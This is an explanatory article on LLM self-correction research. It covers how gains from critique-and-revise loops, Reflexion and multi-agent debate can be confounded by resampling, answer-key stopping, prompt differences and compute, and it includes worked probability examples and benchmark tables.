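# Attributing improvement to self-correction rather than to resampling or prompt effects

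## Why a better second answer does not show that self-correction worked

In language model research, self-correction means that a model revises its own earlier answer during use. Typically the model writes an answer, then a critique of it, then a revised answer. A refinement loop runs these steps for one or more rounds, a pattern *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes as now standard. Revised answers often score higher than first answers, but the critique may not be the reason, because a second answer differs from a first in several other ways that might account for the higher score.

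*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete self-correction exchange with GPT-3.5. Christina is planning a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't show up. She invited 16 friends, and bags cost $2 each. The right answer is 12 bags and $24. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four no-shows, then also multiplied the remaining 12 guests by 0.75, and answered $18. The researchers asked it to review its answer and find problems. It replied that it had been wrong to say that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, recalculated, and got $24. They then asked for an improved answer, and the model repeated $24.

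The critique never mentions the real mistake, which was subtracting the no-shows twice, and the figure of 0.75 comes straight from the question. Redoing the calculation fixed the answer, and the model might well have got it right if someone had asked the question again in a new window. A benchmark would still count this as a success. The same paper also includes a failure. Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that 30 days would cost him $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it reported one that did not exist and changed the answer to $37.50.

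Huang and colleagues call this setting intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no information beyond the question and its own earlier output. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses the term the same way, and its critique prompt contains no correctness labels or outside evidence. Any other information counts as external feedback, such as a calculator's result, a failed software test or a person saying that $18 is wrong. Every loop also needs a stopping signal, which determines when an answer is accepted and the loop ends. In the gift-bag run, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, within a limit of two rounds. In other experiments, the loop stops when the answer passes a test suite or matches the answer key.

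### The first methods and their baselines

Three methods from 2023 influenced much of the later work. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model draft an output, write feedback on it, and rewrite it with all the earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt. Worked examples in the feedback prompt encouraged the model to name a specific phrase and a concrete way to change it. The loop ran for up to four rounds and stopped early if the output met the task's criterion. Across seven tasks and several OpenAI models, scores rose by an average of about 20 percentage points over the same model's one-step output. The gains varied widely by task. GPT-4's preference score on dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while its solve rate on mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics gave it little to correct, since the feedback was "everything looks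 good" in 94% of cases.

In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) called their loop recursive criticism and improvement (RCI). They prompted the model, essentially as in the gift-bag example, to find problems with its previous answer and then improve the answer based on those problems. They designed RCI mainly for an agent that operates web pages by clicking and typing, but they also tried it on eight sets of reasoning questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 77.95% to 85.43%. The loop ran for at most two rounds and stopped as soon as the output matched the answer key.

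*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a self-reflection step turns the score into a written lesson, which the actor receives before its next try. For programming tasks, the evaluator was a set of up to six tests that the model itself had generated. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4 with Reflexion solved 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for a single sample.

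Much depends on that evaluator. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran Reflexion on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with the model evaluating its own answers. It marked every answer correct, so Reflexion never retried and silently reduced to answering once.

Most of the headline results from 2023 come from comparing a self-correction loop with a single attempt. The researchers saw this problem and also tested against repeated attempts. Madaan and colleagues drew four separate outputs from ChatGPT without any feedback, and judges preferred the refined output to all four. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Shinn and colleagues let the plain agent start over without reflections. It stopped improving after six or seven trials, while the reflecting agent finished 130 of 134 tasks. These better comparisons count in the methods' favour, but they are partial, because four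 drafts from the original prompt don't show how one draft from a fuller prompt would have scored.

### The missing comparison

The causal question is what the same model would have scored with the same resources and no critique. Mirzaei frames this in terms of calls to the model. Self-Refine with three rounds takes seven calls: one answer, three critiques and three rewrites. The question is then whether the final answer would have been better or worse if all seven calls had been independent attempts.

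Blind resampling means asking the original question again without showing the model its earlier attempt. This gives several answers but no way to choose among them. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, picks the most common answer and needs no critique or answer key. If seven attempts at the gift-bag question came out as $24 four times, $18 twice and $12 once, the vote would return $24.

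Medical researchers have long faced this kind of problem, and experiments on self-correction can borrow three of their methods. Suppose a clinic enrols patients with very high blood pressure readings in a weekly breathing class and finds lower readings at the end. As *Implementation Science Workshop* explains, a very high reading usually precedes a lower one even if nobody does anything, because part of the extreme value was chance. So a trial keeps an untreated group for comparison. The weekly company may also have helped instead of the breathing, so researchers use an attention-matched control, a second class with the same hours and staff contact but no breathing exercises. Finally, a nurse who knows which patients took the class may record their readings as slightly lower than they are, so the trial withholds that information, which is called blinding.

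### Rival explanations for a better second answer

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce an answer of $18 on one attempt and $24 on the next. When a wrong answer becomes correct after a critique, the model may simply have drawn a different answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), small models gained 4.4% on average after reading hints they had written themselves, yet the researchers who read those hints found them too general, inconsistent or empty. An empty hint seems unlikely to correct an answer. The control is blind resampling, in which the model answers the same questions again without a critique or hint. However, resampling every question doesn't change the expected average score unless something separates the good changes from the bad.

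Self-correction also uses more computation. Mirzaei gives typical figures of 300 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) for a single worked answer and 1,600 for three rounds of self-criticism, and generating more text tends to raise accuracy whatever the text is about. A matched budget controls for this by allowing each method the same number of calls, tokens or computations. Some researchers think the critique adds something beyond its length. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that an explicit critique step helped in most settings. With one 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the score on the MATH500 benchmark from 55.6% to 58.0%, and on the AIME25 competition problems from zero to 6.67%, or two problems out of thirty. Testing whether the content of the critique helps requires a comparison version that replaces the critique with something else of the same token length.

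The later prompt may also contain information that the first one lacked. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write sentences using 20 to 30 listed words. Huang and colleagues point out that the first prompt never clearly required all of the words, whereas the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. A model given this requirement at the start might have needed no critique. Sometimes the new information concerns only format, and the revision fixes the answer's formatting so that a grading script can read it. *The Calibration Floor* attributes most of the apparent gain in models of up to 12 billion parameters to such fixes. The remedy is to put the same instructions in the first prompt.

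An attention-matched control for a critique would be a message that takes up the same turn but has no usable content. Such a message can still change a model's answers. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had users push back against four small open models without giving a reason, and the models corrected some wrong answers and abandoned some right ones. In clinical research, *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* similarly warns that attention controls can contain unintended active ingredients.

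Oracle stopping means using the correct answer to decide when to stop, so that right answers are never revised. Under this rule, the loop would have stopped at $75 on the yogurt question, and GPT-3.5 would not have replaced its correct answer with a wrong one. Accuracy can then rise but not fall, even if the revisions are guesses. Similarly, a clinic that kept measuring each patient until it got a normal reading, and recorded only that reading, would report excellent results for any treatment. A fair experiment either withholds the correct answers from the self-correction loop or also uses them to decide when to stop blind resampling. Kim and colleagues reported that without the correct answers, RCI scored below the single answer on half of their reasoning benchmarks and only matched it on the others.

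Retrying only the questions that the model got wrong, and reporting how many it recovered, can also make self-correction look more effective than it is. These questions start from a score of zero, and some of the failures were bad luck. Cases selected for an extreme first result tend to score closer to average the second time, even without treatment, which is called regression to the mean. *Health Care Hotspotting*, which reports a randomised trial of extra care for people with very high use of health services, shows how large this effect can be. A comparison of the treated patients before and after enrolment suggested a fall of 38 percentage points in admissions. But admissions fell similarly in the control group, and readmission rates within 180 days were 62.3% with the programme and 61.7% without it. The equivalent check for a language model is to resample the same failed questions blind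 and count how many come right.

When a task has no answer key, a grader has to judge quality, and one who expects the revision to be better may score it higher. Madaan and colleagues did their own judging, but without knowing which method had produced which output, so this objection has little force against their human comparisons. Keeping a grader blind can take some care, because the text itself may show which answer is the revision. GPT-3.5's revised gift-bag answer, for example, opens by saying that it has recognised a mistake. Model graders are also biased. Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona and colleagues tested six models and found that all of them favoured their own output, increasingly so with more rounds of revision, according to *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* in Communications of the ACM.

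### Whether the loop is useful and whether the critique is the cause

A team choosing a method for a product wants to know whether the self-correction loop beats other methods at the same price. Anyone who claims that a model can find and fix its own mistakes needs to know whether the critique caused the gain. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found studies that mixed up similar questions. They separate whether a model can improve on its own best first answer from whether the loop's final output is better than that of other methods. To show the first, they require that the initial answer already use all the available information and that the model then improve on it. This rules out gains from weak first prompts and answer keys, but it still seems too lenient as a test of cause, since the improvement could come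 from the extra text.

A loop can easily be useful even if its critique contributes nothing. For example, a coding loop might run a program against good tests and, after a failure, ask the model for a critique and then a new program. It may solve many more tasks than a single attempt would, and a programmer would be right to use it. But if the loop solves as many tasks when the model is asked only for another program, without a critique, then the improvement came from the tests and the retries, and the critique only added cost. Wrongly crediting the critique also matters for anyone who reads critiques as explanations. A reader who trusted GPT-3.5's account of the gift-bag sum would think the mistake was in a number given in the question.

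Feedback can also beat a placebo without beating resampling. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested small code models on 290 cases in which all eight of their earlier attempts had failed the tests. Feedback containing the failed program and facts from running it solved 15 more cases, net, than a placebo of the same shape without those facts, which suggests that the content of the feedback had an effect. Yet blind resampling and the real feedback each solved 26 cases. Seeing the failed program probably made the models worse, and the facts only made up for that. İşcan cautions that a tie in one sample does not prove that the methods are equally good, and that the advantage over the placebo changed direction in a small separate sample.

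## What chance alone predicts when a model answers again

Suppose a model has a probability p = 0.7 of answering a certain question correctly each time it starts afresh. If its first attempt fails, a fresh second attempt still has a 70% chance of success, without any critique or hint. This is the simplest model of blind resampling, and a self-correction loop has to beat the success rate it predicts.

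Questions differ in difficulty, so p varies across a benchmark. In an example with 100 questions in three groups, the model answers each question twice, independently.

| Group | Questions | p | Right at first | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 0.9 | 36 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Middling | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Hard | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| All | 100 | | 54 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

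The first pass gets 54 right on average. On the second pass, 13.8 wrong answers become right and 13.8 right answers become wrong, so the score stays at 54 even though more than a quarter of the results change. The two kinds of change are equally common in every group because the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one, p(1−p), equals the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one, (1−p)p.

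If the model redraws only the 46 questions it failed, it still gains 13.8 correct answers but loses none, so the score rises to 67.8. Oracle stopping has the same effect, because it uses the answer key to decide which questions to redraw. A refinement loop that reached 67.8 this way would seem to have repaired 30% of its mistakes, even if all its critiques were blank.

In general, the probability that the first attempt fails is E[1−p], where E is the average over questions. The probability that it fails and a redraw succeeds is E[p(1−p)]. The share of failed questions that a redraw answers correctly is therefore E[p(1−p)]/E[1−p], which is 0.138/0.46, or 30%, in the example.

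Models with the same average accuracy can differ in how many of their wrong answers become correct by chance when they answer again. If a model had a 54% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, it would score about 54 the first time, and resampling would correct about 54% of its failures. If it always got the same 54 questions right and the other 46 wrong, it would also score 54, but resampling would correct none of its failures. The control therefore has to be a blind resample of the same failures.

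This is regression to the mean, as in the control group of the health-services trial. On the second attempt, the 46 failures rise from 0% to 30% correct, while the 54 successes fall from 100% to 74%. The failures include 15 questions that the model gets right about half the time and four that it usually gets right.

An answer key has a larger effect when the model gets more attempts. In the example, a third attempt at whatever is still wrong brings the total to 74.3, and 20 attempts bring it to 96. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports real results for Claude Opus 4.7, which attempted each of 100 hard questions 20 times. Only 15% of its runs were correct, but it solved 44 of the questions at least once. Using an answer key to pick a correct run wherever there was one would raise its score from 15% to 44% without changing any of the answers.

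Majority voting can also raise the score. With many draws per question, it would pick the right answer for the easy group, and for the middling group too if the wrong answers there are spread over several values. The score would then be about 70. The hard group would mostly stay wrong, because an answer that turns up one time in ten seldom wins a vote.

### The break-even line

To see what a revision step does, an experimenter needs two rates. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If A is the accuracy before revision, then

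net gain = (1−A)c − Aγ.

Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that this is an accounting identity and holds exactly on any set of questions with paired results. The two rates have several names. For example, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls them "recovery rate" and "harm rate".

Setting the net gain above zero and rearranging gives the condition for revision to help:

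c/γ > A/(1−A).

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) propose this as a rule for deciding whether to iterate. The requirement is harder to meet for more accurate models. A model that is right 75% of the time needs a correction rate three times its corruption rate to break even, and one that is right 95% of the time needs a rate 19 times as high. At 95% accuracy, a loop that corrupts 6% of right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

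Independent redrawing falls exactly on the line because (1−A)c and Aγ both equal E[p(1−p)]. The ratio c/γ therefore equals A/(1−A) for any mixture of easy and hard questions. In the example, the correction rate is 30% and the corruption rate is 25.6%, a ratio of 1.17, or 54/46. So in an accurate model, a correction rate well above the corruption rate is not evidence of skill. At 95% accuracy, a model that only redraws its answers will correct errors at 19 times the rate at which it corrupts right answers.

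A loop that clears the line has done better than blind redrawing, apart from sampling error, but its critique may not be the reason. Oracle stopping uses an answer key to leave correct answers unchanged, so the corruption rate is zero and any such loop clears the line as soon as it fixes one question. A revision prompt with better formatting instructions can also clear it.

A net gain can also mean very little. Liu and Meng tried a prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first. The corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 percentage points became a gain of 0.2. The prompt clearly changed the model's behaviour, but the model would have done about as well by never changing an answer. Liu and Meng similarly note that suppressing corruption prevents losses, while real gains need a higher correction rate.

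Accuracy before and after revision usually isn't enough to work out how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it corrupts right ones. Reitich shows this using Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on 200 grade-school problems. Without the answer key, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. That could mean eight corruptions and no corrections, or 17 corruptions and nine corrections. With the answer key, the number rose to 195, and since the procedure never revised a right answer, it must have fixed four of the nine errors. Whether four in nine is impressive depends on how many of those nine GPT-4 would have got right by trying again.

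Some interventions make the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers so unequal that chance isn't a plausible explanation. Reitich gave one model's worked solutions to another model, which then solved the same 500 arithmetic problems again. Given Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones. Llama corrected 32 answers and spoiled 114 when it was given Mistral's solutions. Resampling alone would have produced roughly equal numbers of corrected and spoiled answers in both cases. The other model's solutions had a large effect, which was helpful or harmful depending on which model supplied them.

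### When the critique only decides what to redraw

A critique could help by picking out answers that deserve another try, even if it doesn't improve the next attempt. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates these two effects for factual claims about chemistry. An error disappears only if a checker detects it and the model repairs it, so the share of errors removed is the detection rate times the repair rate. If the checker flags an error but supplies no reference value, the repair rate is the rate at which the model gets the claim right on resampling. That rate is close to zero for an obscure fact the model never learned, so better detection barely improves accuracy.

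Detecting wrong answers could by itself raise the score on the 100 questions. Suppose that in every group the critic flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and the model redraws the flagged answers. On average, this fixes 8.3 answers and spoils 2.8, a gain of about 5.5 points. Perfect flagging would gain the full 13.8 points, the same as using the answer key. A critic that flags right and wrong answers equally often within each group would produce no gain on average.

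To produce a gain, though, the critic's flags must depend on the particular answer and not just on the question. Suppose a critic flags only the 30 hard questions, and flags all of them. It catches 27 of the 46 wrong answers and raises a false alarm on only 3 of the 54 right ones, which looks like excellent error detection. But redrawing those 30 answers fixes 2.7 and spoils 2.7 on average, because a redraw is no more likely to succeed on a hard question than the first attempt was. A study could therefore report that a model detects its own errors well, and that its loop retries the right cases, even when there is no gain.

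### Several rounds of revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended this accounting to repeated rounds. Their "Confidence Level", CL, is the share of right answers that survive a revision, or one minus the corruption rate. Their "Critique Score", CS, is the correction rate. If both stay constant, accuracy after round t depends only on accuracy after the round before:

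Acc(t) = CL × Acc(t−1) + CS × (1 − Acc(t−1)).

The right-hand side adds the right answers that survived to the wrong answers that the model fixed. Repeating the step moves accuracy towards a fixed level, Upp = CS/(1−CL+CS), and the remaining gap shrinks by the factor α = CL−CS each time. Solving the recurrence gives

Acc(t) = Upp − α^t × (Upp − Acc(0)).

With a CL of 0.9 and a CS of 0.3, for example, the limit is 75%. A model starting at 54% accuracy would reach 62.4% after one round and 67.4% after two. The starting accuracy affects how many rounds the model takes to approach the limit, but not the limit itself.

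For independent redrawing in the 100-question example, CL is 0.744 and CS is 0.30, which puts the limit at 54%. The model starts at that accuracy, so its expected accuracy does not change. In general, the limit is above the starting accuracy exactly when the two rates satisfy Liu and Meng's condition.

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets, although not on all 64 combinations. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy. Agreement in the first round is guaranteed, because that prediction is calculated from rates measured in the same round, so only the later rounds test the formula. They also artificially set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, and it always ended up at about the same level. When they used the prompt "Are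 you sure?" on grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point, as the formula allows.

The fit is good evidence that the two rates are fairly stable from round to round, but it does little to explain why wrong answers become right. A model that sometimes kept its previous answer and otherwise redrew from scratch would also return to its usual accuracy from an artificial starting point. A rise above that accuracy needs another cause, but this can hardly be a written critique, because the prompt in these experiments simply asked the question again. The "Critique Score" is a correction rate, so it can be high even when the model writes no critique.

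In the theory's special case for oracle stopping, CL is 1 and accuracy climbs towards 100% as long as the correction rate stays above zero. Yang and colleagues found a close fit here too, for Llama3-8B. But the formula assumes a constant correction rate, which is wrong when questions vary in difficulty. In the 100-question example, the first redraw recovers 30% of the failures. Most of the questions left are hard, so the second redraw recovers only 20% of them. After two redraws, the constant-rate formula predicts 77.5 right answers, but the true expectation is 74.3. A falling correction rate may therefore reflect only which questions are left, so it isn't enough to show that the model has run out of useful criticisms.

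### How much answers change without any treatment

This matters in practice because models' answers vary between runs, even with the random choice of words switched off. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, studied models that train on their own output and, as a control, repeatedly ran an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same tests. On 200 mathematics problems, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, the unchanged model failed nine problems on the second run that it had solved on the first, and solved six that it had failed. A split of nine to six is well within what chance would produce if losses and gains were equally likely.

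Much of this variation came from servers processing requests in batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic. In a separate comparison, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed when 64 requests ran at once, and 4 changed when the requests ran one at a time. So an experimenter can't assume that a "deterministic" setting removes the need for a resampling control.

Chance can make a model seem to acquire new abilities. An untrained model failed 25 competition problems on all 128 attempts at each. In another 128 attempts at each, the same model solved seven of them exactly once. A researcher who had trained the model or given it a critique between the two rounds might have concluded that it had become able to solve those seven. But zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a success probability p of up to about 0.02 per attempt, and at that rate a success in the next 128 would not be surprising.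 Xu and colleagues first thought that requiring two successes would be enough, since it removed all seven cases. But across 110 comparisons between runs of the untrained model, the stricter rule still gave a false positive for 5.8% of the unsolved problems. They eventually pooled many runs of the untrained model into one baseline and tested each problem against it.

Answers to harder questions can be far less stable. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) took questions that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had first answered correctly and had it solve them again without feedback. The second time, it got 59% of the AIME competition problems wrong, as well as 83% of 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

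These figures exaggerate the instability of a typical answer, because the researchers had selected questions that Haiku and two larger models had all got right. Many of Haiku's correct answers to the expert questions were presumably lucky. The AIME figure is still odd. If the second answers were simply fresh draws, the questions a model first got right should be at least as easy for it as the average question, so the share of answers that stay correct shouldn't fall below its overall accuracy. Haiku had failed 51 of the 90 AIME problems, so its first-pass accuracy was at most 43%, and 41% of the selected answers stayed correct. Fresh draws would give that result only if nearly every problem were close to a coin toss for Haiku. The small sample could explain this, or the second run may have differed somewhat from the first.

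Rinberg and colleagues used the re-solve to check whether their procedure damaged right answers. In that procedure, Haiku asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, a stronger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku then revises the solution. In a control version, Haiku answers the questions itself. The procedure turned right answers wrong about as often as a plain re-solve did, and the researchers reasonably concluded that the losses came from Haiku's ordinary inconsistency.

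Ordinary inconsistency also turns some wrong answers right, so chance alone would produce some gains. The control version recovered 22.5% of the failed grade-school problems, 38.1% of the failed algebra problems and 18.3% of the failed AIME problems. Rinberg and colleagues attribute this improvement to self-refinement, but their main results compare three versions of the questioning procedure, none of which is a plain re-solve of the failed questions. The transcripts also point towards chance, because in 31% of the recovered problems the stronger model had answered "yes" to every question, confirming each step that Haiku asked about, and Haiku changed its answer anyway. Rinberg and colleagues think that the act of checking fixed these errors, but solving the problems again without checking would have fixed some of them too.

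### Patterns that look like insight

Some findings about when self-correction works resemble what resampling would produce. Chenghao Yang (2026) claims in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that reflection helps when most of a model's candidate answers are wrong. Resampling alone could explain this pattern, though it is also plausible that models benefit from reflection mainly when they are confused.

If the model draws four candidate answers to each of the 100 questions, about 38 questions will have at most one correct candidate. A candidate picked at random from this group is correct 11% of the time, while a fresh fifth answer to the same questions is correct 20% of the time. About 47 questions will have three or four correct candidates. In this group, a random candidate is correct 90% of the time and a fresh answer 82%. Redrawing therefore appears to help when most candidates are wrong and hurt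 when most are right, but average accuracy across all the questions doesn't change.

The calculation assumes that the candidates used for sorting also supply the baseline score. Using a majority vote over the four candidates as the baseline would make reflection look even better, since the vote is seldom right in the mostly-wrong group. Reflection would have to beat the 20% that a fresh answer scores in that group to show that it adds something. Chance alone predicts a gain in that group and not elsewhere. This pattern is also hard to act on, because without an answer key nobody knows which group a question belongs to.

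*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than stronger ones. Over three rounds of reflection, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors, while DeepSeek reached about 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. The proposed explanation is that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation slips, which a model can easily fix on a second look, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

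Redrawing alone can produce the same ordering. Suppose a stronger model than the one in the 100-question example has a p of 0.99 on 90 questions and 0.1 on the other ten. It gets about 90 right, and most of its failures are on questions it rarely answers correctly. A redraw recovers 18% of its failures, against 30% of the weaker model's. The two explanations are compatible, since a shallow error may be one that the model usually avoids. But if a slip goes away whenever the model redoes the sum, the model may not need to look for it. Resampling each model's failures blind would show how much of the difference remains for reflection to explain.

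### Debate between copies of a model

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, called agents, answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that the revising adds nothing on average. The proof treats an agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. The agent picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then adds one unit of weight to an answer for each time that answer appears among those it can see, including its own.

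This works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose a lone agent's urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same kind. The share of right-answer balls rises to 7/11 with probability 0.6 and falls to 6/11 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is still 0.6. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. Individual debates can drift a long way towards the right or the wrong answer, but the drifts cancel out on average.

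The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to. Identical copies that all see one another's answers meet this condition. So does a single agent that sees only its own previous answer, a setup that Choi and colleagues describe as effectively iterative self-refinement. The theorem therefore covers self-refinement as well as debate, under the same assumptions.

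The theorem depends mostly on those assumptions. Each answer adds one unit of weight however good or bad the argument for it is, and no agent checks anyone's reasoning. If a critique could expose an error, agents would be more likely to move from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but the urn model excludes this. The theorem shows what happens when agents only count answers, and experiments are needed to determine whether real models do more than that.

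Choi and colleagues' experiments mostly favour voting over debate. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks, a single agent averaged 72.1%, two rounds of debate 73.8%, and a vote on the initial answers 76.9%. After five rounds, debate had fallen to 70.5%. A martingale can explain some of this decline, because the average agent gets no worse, but agents that copy one another make the same mistakes, and a vote among them loses its advantage. It can't easily explain the arithmetic questions, where five rounds of debate scored 67%, well below the single agent's 81%. The agents' average accuracy also fell over the rounds on formal logic questions, though elsewhere it stayed mostly flat. Debate seems to have done harm on both the arithmetic and the logic questions.

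They also tried a version in which an agent that hit on the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Accuracy on formal logic rose from 50% to 68% after five rounds. This is oracle stopping again, and Choi and colleagues present it as an upper bound, unreachable in practice. Nudging agents towards the majority answer doesn't require an answer key. It also improved the debates, but on average they still scored slightly below the plain vote.

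Later theoretical work changes the assumptions and reaches different conclusions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents attach confidence scores to their answers, and expected accuracy rises if more confident answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to each agent's update, and training the critique to favour the truth creates an upward drift. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theorem by Hu and colleagues under which debate can beat the initial vote if at least one answer in the pool fits the correct solution strongly and some further conditions hold. In each case the improvement depends on something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and a critique would have to do the same.

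*When Debate Helps* (2026) uses the martingale as a null hypothesis and finds that practical debates can deviate from it. Debate helped more when the initial answers left more room for a correct minority proposal to win. The paper proposes that debate helps when at least one agent has already produced the right answer and the others can recognise it by checking.

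## Re-examinations of the first claims: answer keys and weak first prompts

By late 2023 researchers had noticed weaknesses in the early results. RCI stopped revising as soon as an answer matched the answer key, and at least one Self-Refine task stated its full requirements only at the revision stage. Huang and colleagues reran both kinds of experiment without the suspected advantage. The models they tested are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current models, but the same controls apply to any model.

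### Taking away the answer key

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" uses benchmarks on which earlier papers had reported large gains. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and CommonSenseQA has 1,221 questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options. The HotpotQA set has 100 factual questions that require combining several facts, which the models answered from memory. GPT-3.5 answered all the questions, and GPT-4 answered random samples of 200 from each of the two larger sets. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped when the answer matched the answer key, and in the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

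| Model and benchmark | First answer | With key | No key, round 1 | No key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

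Every score rose with the answer key, and only with it. The largest gain, on CommonSenseQA, was close to what guessing would produce. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of those questions wrong. A guesser who knew only which options had already proved wrong would choose from four options, then three, and would find the right one within two tries half the time. That would raise the score to 87.9%, compared with 89.7% for the loop with critiques. Guessing wouldn't help on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, but a fresh attempt might. The loop corrected 35% of the wrong answers there, but Huang and colleagues didn't test how many the model would have corrected by trying again without seeing its earlier answer or a critique.

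Results without the answer key differ a lot between benchmarks. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. It changed about 330 answers over two rounds, with a net loss of about 16 correct answers. Blind resampling also changes many answers and leaves average accuracy about the same, so a critique with no useful content would produce roughly this result.

On CommonSenseQA, by contrast, GPT-3.5 must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers in a single round. Resampling can't explain a loss that large, so the review prompt itself made the answers worse. One question asked what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound", but after the review prompt it reasoned that fencers normally use blunted swords and switched to "competition". Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this benchmark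 often look somewhat relevant, so a prompt to find a fault can easily lead the model to choose one of them.

### The wording of the review prompt

The prompt in these runs came from RCI and told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried other wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, this time without random sampling. The mildest wording asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. After two rounds with this prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA. Each drop is one question in a sample of 200.

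Under a slightly different wording, GPT-4-Turbo had to determine whether the answer was correct and, if not, find the problems. Its CommonSenseQA score fell to 74.5% after one round and recovered to 81.0% after two. Llama-2 did badly with every wording. Its CommonSenseQA score fell from 64.0% to between 24.0% and 37.5% after one round of review, while random choice among five options would score 20%.

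Huang and colleagues conclude that language models can't properly judge the correctness of their own reasoning. The Llama-2 results fit that conclusion well, but the GPT-4-Turbo results show only that a neutrally worded review made almost no difference. They also argue, intuitively, that if the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be the best one the model can give to it, and a further prompt can only pull the model away from that answer. But asking a model to reason step by step also just adds text, and it often improves answers, so an experiment is needed to find out whether a critique adds useful text.

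### Debate against voting

Huang and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Yilun Du and colleagues in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debate an answer. They used the original prompts but ran the whole GSM8K test set instead of 100 problems. A single answer scored 76.7%, one round of debate (six responses in all) scored 83.2%, and two rounds (nine responses) scored 83.0%.

Majority voting scored 82.5% with three responses, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. Debate beats a vote among three answers, which was the comparison in the original study, but loses by 5.2 points when both methods get nine responses. Voting on three answers, with no discussion, gives nearly all of debate's improvement over a single answer. Matching the number of responses favors debate, because each agent also has to read the other agents' answers. Later trials match the number of tokens instead.

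The result agrees with Choi and colleagues' theorem that debate adds nothing on average to the agents' initial beliefs. Huang and colleagues similarly interpret debate as a kind of voting in which the models count the votes. They recommend ruling out the effect of selecting among several answers before claiming that debate produces self-correction.

### A requirement missing from the first prompt

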